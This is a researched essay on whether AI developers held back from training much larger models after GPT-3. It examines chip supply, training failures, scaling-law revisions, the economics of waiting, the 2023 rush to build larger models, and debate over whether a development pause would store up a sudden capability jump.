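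Engineers can solve this problem by saving checkpoints more often and automating the restarts. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that a system of a million GPUs would have a failure every three minutes, and argues that even this would not stop companies from training larger models. According to slides for a talk by sam.onl (2026), Meta handled 99% of Llama 3.1's failures automatically. But that was in 2024, and in late 2021 Meta's engineers were still restarting a 992-chip run by hand.

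Training could also fail when every chip was working. Several times during the OPT-175B run, the loss rose sharply instead of falling. Zhang and colleagues recovered by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate, which sets how far each step changes the parameters. They also tried a simpler training algorithm, saw progress stall, and changed back. Before the main run, they had dropped some text collections that seemed to make a 1.3-billion-parameter model less stable.

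PaLM had similar trouble. Molybog, Albert and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write that Google saw dozens of spikes in the loss, while *COPUS* (2026) puts the number at roughly 20. Each time, Google's engineers went back about 100 steps and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of text. The spikes did not return when they later fed the skipped text to the model, so the text caused trouble only in combination with the model's state at that moment.

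Molybog and colleagues at Meta reproduced the problem on different chips with different software and text. A model with 546 billion parameters had prominent spikes, one with 65 billion had milder ones, and models with 30 billion and 7 billion had no explosive ones. They attribute the spikes to Adam, the standard algorithm for updating parameters. Adam divides a running average of each parameter's recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. This usually works well, but when successive gradients become correlated, the update can become large and point in a direction almost unrelated to lowering the loss. They say they would need to test other algorithms to confirm the theory.

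Their results strongly support the commenter on Jones's post who thought that engineers might have to work up to a trillion parameters in stages. Small models could help a laboratory predict a large model's final loss, but not the spikes. Molybog and colleagues also found that spikes were more likely in deep models trained with large batches, which a company needs to keep 33,000 chips busy.

Even so, the spikes delayed training but didn't prevent it. Google had to repeat around 2,000 steps because of twenty spikes. BLOOM, as large as GPT-3, had only one and recovered quickly. A more insidious risk is a bug that makes the model slightly worse without stopping the run. *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* warns that such errors can go unnoticed for a long time, and nobody could afford to restart a $500 million run.

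### What was possible, and for whom

A training run with ten times GPT-3's compute was physically possible for the richest companies by late 2020 or early 2021. OpenAI's first machine could have finished one in five months without interruptions. By April 2021, 3,072 A100s could have finished one in 97 days, or about six months with interruptions as bad as OPT-175B's. A company could have avoided the problem of splitting a much larger model across chips by training one of GPT-3's size on ten times as much text. The chips and software allowed this, although it was an inefficient use of compute under the scaling law of the time.

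Hardware limited Google even less. The 4,096 TPU v3 chips that trained Gopher could have completed a tenfold run in four to five months at the speeds estimated above. DeepMind finished with Gopher by December 2020, so Google could have had the larger model by the middle of 2021. Instead it published PaLM in April 2022. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts LaMDA at 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, 50% more than Epoch's estimate. By that figure, Google went from 1.8 times GPT-3's compute with LaMDA to 8 times with PaLM in less than a year. Google may have chosen to wait for the TPU v4. Waiting a few months would have been sensible, since PaLM's cluster could do a tenfold run in about seven weeks.

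No one could have completed a training run with 100 times GPT-3's compute in 2020. If an outside customer had placed its order in July 2020 and taken as long as OpenAI did after its March 2021 deal, it would have finished training in December 2021. That date is optimistic because A100s were scarcer in 2020, nobody had yet published software for training on thousands of them, and GPT-4 probably used less than 100 times GPT-3's compute. The first half of 2022 is more realistic.

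Google might have managed it slightly sooner, because it controlled its own chip design and its engineers could avoid some of the difficulties. *Scalable Training of Language Models using JAX pjit and TPUv4* reports that extremely large models can be trained on TPU v4s without a pipeline, which avoids the idle time a pipeline causes. But Google would have needed five clusters the size of PaLM's to finish in three months, and there is no public evidence that it had that many TPU v4s in 2021.

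### Shortages as the result of earlier decisions

A defender of the overhang hypothesis can reply that chips and software were scarce in 2021 only because nobody had ordered them in 2019. Nvidia and its manufacturers plan production around expected demand, and Google decides how many TPUs to build. If executives had believed in scaling two years earlier, more chips might have been available in 2021.

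The history of the software supports this. Between September 2019 and April 2021, the combined speed that Nvidia reported for training one language model rose from 15 to 502 petaflop/s, though the later figure is inflated because it counts repeated calculations. Nvidia's later paper has 12 authors and the ZeRO paper has four. The groups behind them may have been larger, but any of the companies Jones named could have paid for such work many times over. Two admissions also support this. Kevin Scott said Microsoft had constrained the ambitions of its deep learning teams, and Sergey Brin said Google had not invested enough in scaling its compute.

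What people knew in 2019 weakens this argument, however. Kaplan and colleagues had not yet published their scaling laws, and the largest language models had around 10 billion parameters. An executive who ordered 162,000 V100s that year would have had very little evidence to justify spending $1.6 billion, and Nvidia was about to replace those chips with much faster ones. Declining to order them was an institutional decision, but a reasonable one, and calling it friction would fault every company for not predicting the future. Almost any shortage can be traced to an earlier choice, so anyone making this argument has to say when that choice became a mistake.

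The natural starting point is the publication of GPT-3, because from then on executives could see that scaling had worked and could order A100s. An executive who came to believe in scaling in January 2021 and wanted a run 100 times larger that year would have been limited by the supply of chips. One who came to believe in it in June 2020 and was willing to wait two years could have had the chips in time. Over those two years, at least for companies that could pay, not ordering chips was a bigger obstacle than the limited supply.

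Engineering experience was harder to get in advance, because loss spikes appeared only in large models and the worst hardware problems only in large clusters. A tenfold run in late 2020 would have exposed many of these problems, so by not attempting one, the companies also delayed learning what they needed to know for the larger run.

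## What a run 100 times larger would have bought

A company that obtained the chips for a 100-fold run would still have had to divide the compute between parameters and text. The best published advice in 2020 was to put most of it into parameters. DeepMind found in 2022 that this was a mistake. By its formula, a 100-fold run planned the old way would have produced a better model than GPT-3, but a run 8 to 20 times the size of GPT-3's could have matched that better model with a better split.

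### The 2020 recipe

Compute-optimal training means splitting a compute budget between parameters and text in the way that gives the lowest predicted loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that the best number of parameters N and the best number of tokens D grow with compute C like this:

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

With 100 times the compute, a model should have about 29 times as many parameters but be trained on only 3.5 times as much text. Scaling up GPT-3 this way gives a model with 5 trillion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens.

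In the fitted curves behind this advice, doubling the text lowers the loss by about 6%, and doubling the parameters by only 5%. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the advice therefore seems at first to contradict the curves. But larger models learn more from each token, so Kaplan and colleagues recommended training a very large model and stopping early, while its loss was still about 10% above the level it would eventually reach. Researchers usually continued to within about 2%. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that stopping early takes 2.7 times as many parameters but 65% less compute to reach the same loss.

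Other developers largely followed this approach. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG were much larger than GPT-3 but trained on about as much text.

### The dispute over the breakdown

The breakdown that Kaplan and colleagues expected near 10^4 petaflop/s-days comes from combining three of their formulas, with C in petaflop/s-days:

- Loss predicted from compute: L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050
- Text used by an efficient run: D = 4 × 10^10 × C^0.26
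- Lowest loss that this much text allows: L = (5.4 × 10^13 / D)^0.095

At GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days, the first formula gives a loss of 1.76 and the third allows anything down to 1.62, so they agree. For a run 100 times larger, the first gives 1.40. But the run would use only about 1.1 trillion tokens, and the third formula allows nothing below 1.45 with that much text. At least one of the formulas must fail before then. (These figures leave out a small adjustment for batch size.)

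The crossing point is very sensitive to the constants. The rounded values above put it near 10^5 petaflop/s-days, ten times the paper's estimate.

It was also unclear what would happen at the crossing. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that a model there might have extracted all the reliable information in its text, in which case more compute would achieve little. A milder possibility was that the loss would keep falling along the slower curve set by the amount of text. The 100-fold run could then have lowered the loss to 1.45 at best, still achieving almost nine-tenths of the improvement the compute formula predicted.

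A commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* argued that GPT-3 was already close to the limit, and that text was now a tighter constraint than computing power. Jones found it strange that nobody else had raised this. He suspected the limit came from the 1,024-token passages in the experiments rather than from language itself. Another commenter replied that the crossing could be anywhere between 10^4 and 10^6 petaflop/s-days. GPT-3 was still exactly on the curve, and its longer 2,048-token passages had probably pushed the crossing further away, perhaps beyond the 100-fold to 1,000-fold increases under discussion.

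The commenter's own range is less reassuring, because a 100-fold run would take 3.6 × 10^5 petaflop/s-days, which is well inside the range, and a 1,000-fold run would exceed it.

In October 2020, OpenAI's researchers returned to the problem in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*. They expected the compute curve to bend near the crossing and then follow the text curve, but wrote that they were not certain. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the scaling "inconsistency"*, found their new argument appealing and concluded that the amount of text would soon become the limiting factor. By the end of 2020, anyone planning a 100-fold run had good reason to doubt the recipe, but no replacement had been published.

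### The 2022 correction

The replacement came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. This team at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways:

1. They trained models of fixed sizes for four different lengths of time and recorded which model had the lowest loss at each amount of compute.
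2. They fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes with each, and found the size at which the loss was lowest.
3. They fitted a formula for the loss to all the results.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer, that parameters and text should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, a model should have about 3.2 times as many parameters and train on about 3.2 times as much text. Under the 2020 recipe, it would have had about 5.5 times as many parameters and trained on about 1.8 times as much text.

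Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the difference to the learning rate, which engineers normally lower gradually during training. A model does best if this decline ends when training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model, so a loss measured partway through a run was higher than it would have been in a run planned to end there. Most of Kaplan's models were also much smaller than Hoffmann's, and the relationship between compute and loss curves slightly at larger sizes.

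DeepMind tested the new rule by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times as much text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Professional forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%. On BIG-bench, another large collection of tests, Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on only four of 62 tasks.

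The experiments behind the correction cost far less than a 100-fold run would have. The largest budget in the second method was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, about 1% of GPT-3's compute. A company about to spend $500 million could have run similar experiments first, and the disputed breakdown gave it a reason to. But even a capable laboratory might not have done so, since DeepMind worked out the better split only after training a large model, Gopher, with the old one.

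### Comparing the runs

The formula from the third method is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text. The second term is the extra loss from too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from too little text. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives

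L = 1.69 + 0.061 + 0.251 ≈ 2.00

The shortage of text costs GPT-3 about four times as much as its limited size. A 100-fold run planned with the 2020 recipe would cut the smaller term by two-thirds but the larger one by less than a third:

L = 1.69 + 0.019 + 0.177 ≈ 1.89

With 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, the same compute would train a model with 512 billion parameters on 10.2 trillion tokens:

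L = 1.69 + 0.042 + 0.093 ≈ 1.83

However, these constants are slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of DeepMind's results from the colours of points in a graph and refitted the formula. They found that rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the text term by about 13% for a typical dataset. DeepMind's fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and one of the lead researchers confirmed this.

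There had been signs of an error. The published constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods gave roughly 20. The stated uncertainty was also so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

Besiroglu and colleagues obtained E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. These constants bring the best ratio back to about 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares the two sets of constants and adds three other ways to plan a larger run. Jones had assumed that the amount of training text should grow with the square root of compute.

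| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Loss with published constants | Loss with corrected fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 |
| 10 times, 2020 recipe | 940 billion | 560 billion | 1.94 | 1.96 |
| 10 times, GPT-3's size with more text | 175 billion | 3 trillion | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| 100 times, 2020 recipe | 5 trillion | 1 trillion | 1.89 | 1.92 |
| 100 times, Jones's assumption | 1.75 trillion | 3 trillion | 1.85 | 1.90 |
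| 100 times, 20 tokens per parameter | 512 billion | 10.2 trillion | 1.83 | 1.89 |

The conclusion holds with the corrected fit, but the mistake looks less serious. With the published constants, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute that followed the 2020 recipe achieves 65% of the improvement that the better split offers. A run with the better split could match that result with about 8.4 times GPT-3's compute. With the corrected fit, the recipe achieves 78% of the improvement, and the matching run needs about 20 times GPT-3's compute. A company that followed the recipe would therefore have wasted 80% to 92% of its compute.

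Jones's more cautious assumption is much better than the recipe. It matches the growth rate that DeepMind later found, and it gets 86% to 94% of the available improvement with less than a third of the text.

If OpenAI had kept GPT-3's size and trained it on ten times as much text, it would have gained between 84% and 103% of what the 100-fold run would have gained with the 2020 recipe. At Jones's prices, this would have cost $50 million instead of $500 million. In 2020, nobody had published a reason to try it, so this part of the missed opportunity came from a lack of knowledge rather than from institutional friction. A tenfold run planned with the 2020 recipe would still have gained almost 60% as much as the 100-fold run.

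### From loss to capability

The gap between Gopher and Chinchilla suggests that a difference of 0.1 in the loss is not trivial. Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU, although the formula puts its loss only 0.06 below Gopher's with the published constants, or 0.03 with the corrected ones. The 100-fold run with the 2020 recipe would have improved on GPT-3's loss by about 0.12 or 0.09 respectively, which is two to three and a half times the difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla.

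Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth progress in the loss could hide apparently sudden changes in ability. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* describes such a change in GPT-3, whose text was qualitatively better than GPT-2's and showed signs of concepts that the smaller model had missed. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Branwen observed that standard tests largely failed to measure this change. He guessed from the trend lines that a model with 10 trillion parameters would solve many of those tests.

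Megatron-Turing NLG is a less encouraging precedent for such a model. It had three times GPT-3's parameters but was trained on slightly less text, so the formula predicts a loss only about 0.01 lower. It beat GPT-3 by 1 to 3 points on three common-sense tests that Hoffmann and colleagues list, though by almost 18 on a fourth. A manager who judged scaling by this model could reasonably have concluded that making models larger no longer improved them much.

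The formula also doesn't account for the quality of the training text. The losses in the table are predictions for models trained on DeepMind's text, not measurements of GPT-3. By the formula, Gopher was barely better than a model of GPT-3's size, but it scored 16 points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU. Better text or training methods probably account for much of that gap, so a company that enlarged GPT-3 without improving its data might have been disappointed.

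The predictions for the largest models also go far beyond the evidence. A model with 5 trillion parameters is over 300 times larger than any that DeepMind used to fit the formula. In one test in *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a rival formula, DeepMind's formula had errors about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. An error that grows with the number of parameters could change the order of the rows, though an error common to all of them would not.

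The evidence supports the claim that a run 100 times larger would have produced a more capable model, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The evidence is weaker that a company needed a run that large to get the gain.

### Finding the text

*The Scaling Hypothesis* notes that GPT-3 was trained on only about half of the text collected for it. OpenAI therefore had roughly 500 to 600 billion tokens, and a company following the 2020 recipe would have needed about twice as many. A company could probably have collected that much, since DeepMind had 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla by March 2022.

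The better split needed about 10 trillion tokens, roughly seven times what Chinchilla used. Web pages were easier to collect than the books Jones had counted on, but harder to clean. For the dataset behind their 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues had kept only pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. This left about 23 billion tokens, so a filter that strict could not have supplied trillions.

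Hoffmann and colleagues expected more text to help only if it was of high quality. They warned that larger datasets would contain more private information and toxic language. They also warned that developers would have to take extra care to keep test questions out of the training data, which OpenAI had failed to do with GPT-3.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, so enough usable text existed by then. It is harder to say how soon a determined company could have collected it. But a shortage of text would have reduced the benefit of a larger run without eliminating it. The company could have trained the model Jones had in mind with 3 trillion tokens, or the one in the 2020 recipe with 1 trillion.

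### Would anyone have been able to use it?

A newly trained model continues text, which is different from doing what a user asks. If someone types a question, the model may add more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. GPT-3 users learned to get around this by writing the start of a document in which the answer would come next, often with a few worked examples. Developers built products this way from June 2020, but it took skill and patience.

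Instruction tuning is fine-tuning that teaches a model to respond to requests. OpenAI trained its instruction-tuned model, InstructGPT, on answers that people had written and on their ratings of the model's own answers. OpenAI's raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. By that measure, instruction tuning did more for users than a 100-fold increase in parameters.

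This seems to make a larger raw model much less valuable, but fine-tuning takes little compute, so a company could have added it almost as soon as the model was ready. A company that ordered its chips in July 2020 would have finished a 100-fold run between December 2021 and the middle of 2022. Google had taught FLAN to follow written instructions by September 2021, and OpenAI gave its customers the InstructGPT models in January 2022. The better split became public only in March 2022, when the company would already have used most of its compute.

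The lack of instruction tuning was therefore a weak reason not to start the run in 2020, but it may explain why few people could see what the run would be worth. Gwern later wrote that nobody inside or outside OpenAI had foreseen how popular "a somewhat improved InstructGPT and more convenient web interface" would become. Executives who had tried only the raw GPT-3 were judging a product most people would have found awkward.

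The 5-trillion-parameter model would also have been expensive to use. At two bytes per parameter, storing it takes 10 terabytes, the memory of more than 300 V100s. GPT-3 needs about 11 V100s, and a model trained with the better split would have needed 32. Hoffmann and colleagues stress that smaller models also cost less to use, a benefit that grows with the number of users.

### Waiting or building

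Suppose that a company intends to do the run eventually and is deciding whether to order the chips in mid-2020 or two years later. It should build early if

p × (R × T + F) > S

Here p is the probability that the model is good enough to sell, R is the extra yearly profit from having it early, and T is the number of years gained. F is the lasting value of having been first, such as customers and staff who stay after rivals catch up, and S is the money the company saves by waiting. The formula leaves out interest and the chance to cancel the project if the evidence turns bad, both of which favour waiting.

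Based on Cottier's estimate for OPT-175B, waiting two years would have cut the price of a run 100 times larger than GPT-3 from Jones's $500 million to about $170 million. The wait would have saved about $330 million, or more than $1 billion if Cottier's higher estimate for GPT-3 is right.

Profits are harder to estimate. OpenAI's main business goal in 2022 was $100 million in revenue, so $50 million a year in extra profit from a much better model would have seemed optimistic. The next table uses two years for T and 70% for p, the chance of success that a commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* was willing to assume.

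| Assumption | Extra yearly profit | Lasting value of being first | Expected benefit of building early | Benefit minus $330 million saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small market, rivals catch up | $50 million | none | $70 million | −$260 million |
| Small market, some lasting advantage | $50 million | $500 million | $420 million | +$90 million |
| Large market, rivals catch up | $500 million | none | $700 million | +$370 million |
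| Large market, the first company keeps it | $500 million | $10 billion | $7.7 billion | +$7.4 billion |

Even a company that fully believed in scaling had good reason to wait if the market looked small and rivals could catch up. To justify building early, it would have needed about $236 million a year in extra profit if it gained no lasting advantage, or $50 million a year plus a lasting advantage worth about $371 million.

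Including better methods strengthens the case for waiting. By mid-2022 a company could have matched the 2020-style run with about 20 times GPT-3's compute, using the corrected fit, for about $35 million. This raises the saving from waiting to $465 million and turns the second row of the table into a loss of $45 million. Nobody could have known the size of this improvement in advance, but a company could reasonably have expected some, since researchers had been finding more efficient methods for years.

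An advantage might not last long, because without patent protection a rival can copy a successful model and even give the copy away to researchers, as Meta did with OPT-175B. This supports a low value for F.

But a company can protect a model without patents by selling access to it without revealing how it was made. A rival that starts only after seeing the model still has to build a cluster. OpenAI needed about 17 months to go from funding to a finished GPT-4, so the first company could have expected a lead of perhaps a year and a half, slightly less than the two years assumed in the table. The lead could also bring in customers and attract researchers who want to work with the best model.

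On the evidence available in 2020, it is hard to call the decision to wait on the run Jones described a mistake. It was a mistake only if R or F was much larger than most executives could see at the time. Jones did expect such a large market, because he thought these models would replace a large amount of human work. An executive who ignored that possibility out of contempt for language models was still showing institutional friction, even if a careful calculation would have led to the same decision.

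Skipping the tenfold run is much harder to excuse. At the same prices, it would have cost $50 million in 2020 and $17 million two years later, so waiting saved only $33 million. An extra $24 million a year in profit would have justified the 2020 run, even if it brought no lasting advantage. The company would also have learned whether the hundredfold run was worth paying for.

If a rival builds first, a company that waits loses the chance to earn F and may have to win customers back, so waiting is safest when everyone else seems to be waiting. In 2021 outsiders could see several models about the size of GPT-3 but none that was clearly much better, so a company that held back had little sign that it was falling behind.

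## What happened when the money came in 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, nobody had published a model trained with at least ten times GPT-3's compute. In 2023 seven organisations did, according to *Compute-intensive models*: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Amazon, the Chinese company SenseTime, the start-up Inflection AI and a government research institute in the United Arab Emirates. Some of the compute estimates are rough, and three of the seven organisations reached only about 12 times GPT-3's compute.

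The rush allows a rough before-and-after comparison. When a company has decided to build a much larger model and has plenty of money, any remaining delay comes mostly from engineering and chip supply. Subtracting that delay from the earlier one leaves the part that institutions might explain.

Belief in scaling had spread before ChatGPT, at least inside Google. In a 2022 comment under *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Gwern Branwen wrote that Google Brain and DeepMind had "moved enormously towards scaling" since May 2020. He now thought that constraints from the top were probably the bigger problem, because neither laboratory seemed able to release products. He was less sure about Meta's research laboratory, where Yann LeCun still scoffed at scaling, and he guessed that enthusiasts there felt discouraged from proposing such work openly. The main change at Google after November 2022 was therefore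 in how urgently its executives wanted a large model, rather than in what its researchers believed.

### How long the larger models took

On 20 April 2023, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced that Google Brain and DeepMind would merge under Demis Hassabis. Alba and Love (2023) described the merger as Google's latest move to avoid falling behind in AI. In the announcement, quoted by 9to5Google (2023), Pichai put Jeff Dean in charge of the most important technical projects. The first of these, a series of models that could handle images and other media as well as text, became Gemini.

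Work on Gemini may have begun a little before the merger. In The Transcript Desk's *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next* (2026), Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, says he believes it started "in early 2023". Before that, he led work on general-purpose models at DeepMind, while Dean helped steer PaLM and PaLM 2 at Google. Dean had complained in his memo about this kind of fragmentation, and he told Fortune (2024) that the merger let Google pool its compute for one large effort.

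Google announced Gemini 1.0 Ultra, probably the first 100-fold model, seven and a half months after the merger and at most eleven months after work on Gemini began.

Epoch AI guesses that Google used more than nine times as many TPU v4 chips for Gemini Ultra as for PaLM. Combining two equal laboratories would only have doubled the supply, so if the guess is right, most of the chips came from elsewhere in the company or from new production. Google could hardly have made and installed them all after April and still finished a three-month run by December, so many were probably already in its data centres doing other work, or on their way there. This is good evidence that the way Google allocated its chips was holding it back by late 2022, but it doesn't show that Google had so many chips in 2020 or 2021.

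Gwern writes that the merger ended DeepMind's research on Gato, a single model that could play games, control a robot and hold a conversation, because Pichai wanted the laboratory to concentrate on building a rival to ChatGPT.

The lag for Google's first run with at least ten times GPT-3's compute can't be calculated, because the run probably started well before Google Brain and DeepMind merged. Google released PaLM 2, which used 23 times GPT-3's compute, three weeks after the merger, and training it on a cluster like PaLM's would have taken about three and a half months. Google may have planned the run before ChatGPT came out.

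Meta's clearest date of commitment is February 2023, when Mark Zuckerberg announced its generative AI team, and xAI's is July 2023, when Elon Musk announced the company. The table measures lags up to publication because training dates are not public for most of these models. OpenAI's lag is therefore 24 months in the table, rather than the 17 months it took to finish training GPT-4.

| Organisation | Commitment | First model past 10 times GPT-3 | Lag | First model near or past 100 times | Lag |
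|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | January to April 2023 | PaLM 2, May 2023 (23 times) | unknown | Gemini 1.0 Ultra, December 2023 (159 times) | 8 to 11 months |
| xAI | July 2023 | Grok-1.5, March 2024 (29 times) | 8 months | Grok-2, August 2024 (94 times) | 13 months |
| Meta | February 2023 | Llama 3 70B, April 2024 (25 times) | 14 months | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 (121 times) | 17 months |
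| OpenAI | March 2021 | GPT-4, March 2023 (67 times) | 24 months | GPT-4 | 24 months |

The figure for Grok-1.5 is a guess halfway between the estimates for the models before and after it. The model before it, Grok-1, reached about nine times GPT-3's compute in November 2023, four months after Musk's announcement. Grok-2 falls just short of 100 times on Epoch's estimate, so Grok-3 was the first xAI model to pass that mark, 19 months after the announcement. But Grok-3 used almost 1,500 times GPT-3's compute, so its release date is weak evidence of how soon xAI could have reached 100 times. By then xAI had Colossus, a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At 40% of their peak speed, those chips could complete a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute in about nine days.

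A company could move quickly even without the resources of Google or Musk. The French start-up Mistral AI was nine months old when it released Mistral Large in February 2024. Epoch estimates that training the model used 36 times as much compute as training GPT-3, based on reports that the training cost less than €20 million.

### The chip shortage

These companies were competing for the same scarce chips. In mid-2022 Gwern expected the H100, the A100's successor, to come out soon. In Epoch's list of runs above ten times GPT-3's compute, the first model trained on H100s was Inflection-2, which appeared in November 2023 and used 5,000 of them. Meta used 16,384 for Llama 3.1, published eight months later, and xAI's 100,000-chip run followed in February 2025.

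Other developers used older chips or whatever they could find. Amazon, one of the world's largest buyers of computing equipment, used 13,760 A100s for its Titan model of September 2023. The start-up Reka got about 2,500 H100s and 2,500 A100s from several suppliers. Companies had other reasons to use A100s, including software that already worked on them, so these choices are only indirect evidence of how long buyers had to wait.

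Google, which didn't depend on Nvidia, produced its 100-fold model faster than xAI and six to nine months faster than Meta. The shortage may explain some of the gap with Meta, but Google had also trained PaLM and PaLM 2, whereas Meta's largest earlier models were much closer to GPT-3 in compute.

### Dividing the earlier delay

The first model trained with 100 times GPT-3's compute came out 42 months after the GPT-3 paper. If we treat a company's lag as the time engineering and supply required, other factors could explain the rest of the 42 months. That remainder is 31 to 34 months using Google's lag, 29 using xAI's and 25 using Meta's.

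These remainders are too large, because building the same model was much easier in 2023 than in 2020. Nvidia reported that H100s ran at 41% to 42% of their peak speed when it trained its Nemotron-4 340B model. At that speed, about 9,900 H100s could finish Jones's 100-fold run in three months. The same run would have taken 33,000 A100s or 162,000 V100s. By 2023, a company needed no more chips for this run than OpenAI had in the machine that trained GPT-3.

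The price had fallen too. To estimate Mistral Large's compute, Epoch assumed that H100s cost €1.90 an hour and ran at 30% of their peak speed. On those assumptions, a run with 100 times GPT-3's compute would have cost about €56 million, compared with Jones's figure of $500 million. Developers could also use DeepMind's formula for dividing compute between parameters and text, use training software already tested on thousands of chips, and hire people who had worked on large training runs.

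OpenAI's lag is a better guide to 2020, since OpenAI had to use A100s and rebuild its training software. Subtracting its 24-month lag from the 42-month wait for a 100-fold model leaves 18 months, which is roughly the most that institutions could have added if none of OpenAI's lag was avoidable. Some of it probably was, because OpenAI spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4 after training it.

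The 18 months also include any time that companies spent waiting for good reasons. ChatGPT frightened executives who had ignored language models, but it also gave them their first strong evidence that spending hundreds of millions of dollars on such a model could earn a return. A company that had carefully weighed the costs and benefits in 2020 and decided to wait would also have changed its mind in early 2023. The sudden spending therefore doesn't show whether executives had been wrong to hold back or right to wait until the evidence changed.

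By the same calculation, more of the delay for a tenfold run came from something other than engineering. GPT-4, the first published model past that mark, came almost 34 months after the GPT-3 paper. Subtracting Meta's lag of 14 months leaves about 20 months, and subtracting xAI's lag of eight leaves about 26. Better chips make less difference to this result, because the V100s of 2020 were already enough for a tenfold run.

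The comparison covers only three companies, all of which succeeded. The table lists finished models, so it omits any company that committed in 2023 and gave up or is still trying. The commitment dates are also the dates of public announcements. Meta had placed its large GPU order before Zuckerberg's announcement, so its true lag was longer than 17 months.

### Does holding back store up a sudden jump?

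If companies can hold back for years and then catch up when the money arrives, they might also catch up after a deliberate pause in training. Some people who worry about advanced AI have opposed pauses for this reason. They argue that chips and methods would keep improving during a pause, so developers could make a much larger jump when it ended, leaving safety researchers little time to study the models in between.

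*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a LessWrong post drafted in August 2023 and published in May 2024, disputes this argument's claim that growth after a pause would be so fast that researchers would have less time to study models close to superhuman ability than if nobody had paused. It leaves aside the argument's other claim, that researchers will learn most about making AI safe by studying those models.

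One illustration of the overhang argument uses a scale of AI capability from 0 to 10. Without a pause, AI gains one point in each of ten periods. With a pause, it stays at 0 for nine periods and gains all ten points in the last. Both paths reach 10, but the pause leaves researchers almost no time with models at levels 5 to 9.

The author doubts that AI would gain all ten points so quickly. A pause would reduce demand for chips, so manufacturers would invest less in designing and making them. Companies would also spend less on research and on the systems needed for large runs, and fewer people would enter the field. Much of this work has to be done in order, so money couldn't make it all happen at once when the pause ended. The author took the chip shortage of 2023 as strong evidence for this view, because it showed that supply could fall behind demand even without a pause.

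The overhang argument depends heavily on how quickly developers use up the overhang. Suppose that without a pause, AI would take two years to go from today's level to a dangerous one. If developers need two years to catch up after a three-year pause, researchers lose no time with advanced models and gain three years to prepare. If developers catch up in six months, researchers lose 18 months of work with those models but still gain three years to prepare. The argument therefore holds only if developers catch up very quickly and there is strong reason to think that time with advanced models is worth more than time before them.

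A commenter drew the opposite conclusion from the shortage and estimated how much training runs might jump in scale after a three-year pause. The commenter assumed that Nvidia would release three new generations of chips, each four times faster than the last, for a factor of 64. Equal progress in algorithms would give another factor of 64, and doubling spending each year would give a factor of 8. Multiplied together, these would make the first run after the pause about 32,000 times larger in effective compute.

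That figure is too high, judging by the commenter's own example. Nvidia's 3090 and 4090 gaming cards came out two years apart, and at that pace three years of progress multiplies speed by 8, not 64. The total is then about 4,100, which is still enormous, though much of this growth would have happened even without a pause. The calculation estimates how much progress a pause might postpone, but it does not show that developers could make up for all of it in a few months.

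The commenter had a stronger objection to the claim about demand. They argued that a realistic pause would probably cap only the largest training runs, while gamers and companies running existing models would keep buying chips. The author replied that Nvidia surely plans its production around what it expects the big laboratories to buy. Others suggested that the shortage reflected physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories, or a near-monopolist keeping output low to raise profits. If the monopoly explanation is right, the shortage is poor evidence of how long a catch-up would take, because new competitors could end it.

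Another participant thought that a cap on the largest runs would leave about 90% of the overhang problem in place, and would also let new companies catch up with the leading laboratories while the cap lasted. Someone else preferred to limit chip factories, arguing that a five-year delay to a factory would be harder to make up than a delay in writing software. Gwern's 2022 essay offers some support for this. He writes that hard drive prices never returned to their earlier trend after floods in Thailand disrupted manufacturing.

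The years from 2020 to 2023 are a limited test of these arguments, because nobody had agreed to pause. Chips improved throughout, which fits the commenter's view that demand from elsewhere would keep hardware improving. Training compute grew slowly in 2021 and faster afterward.

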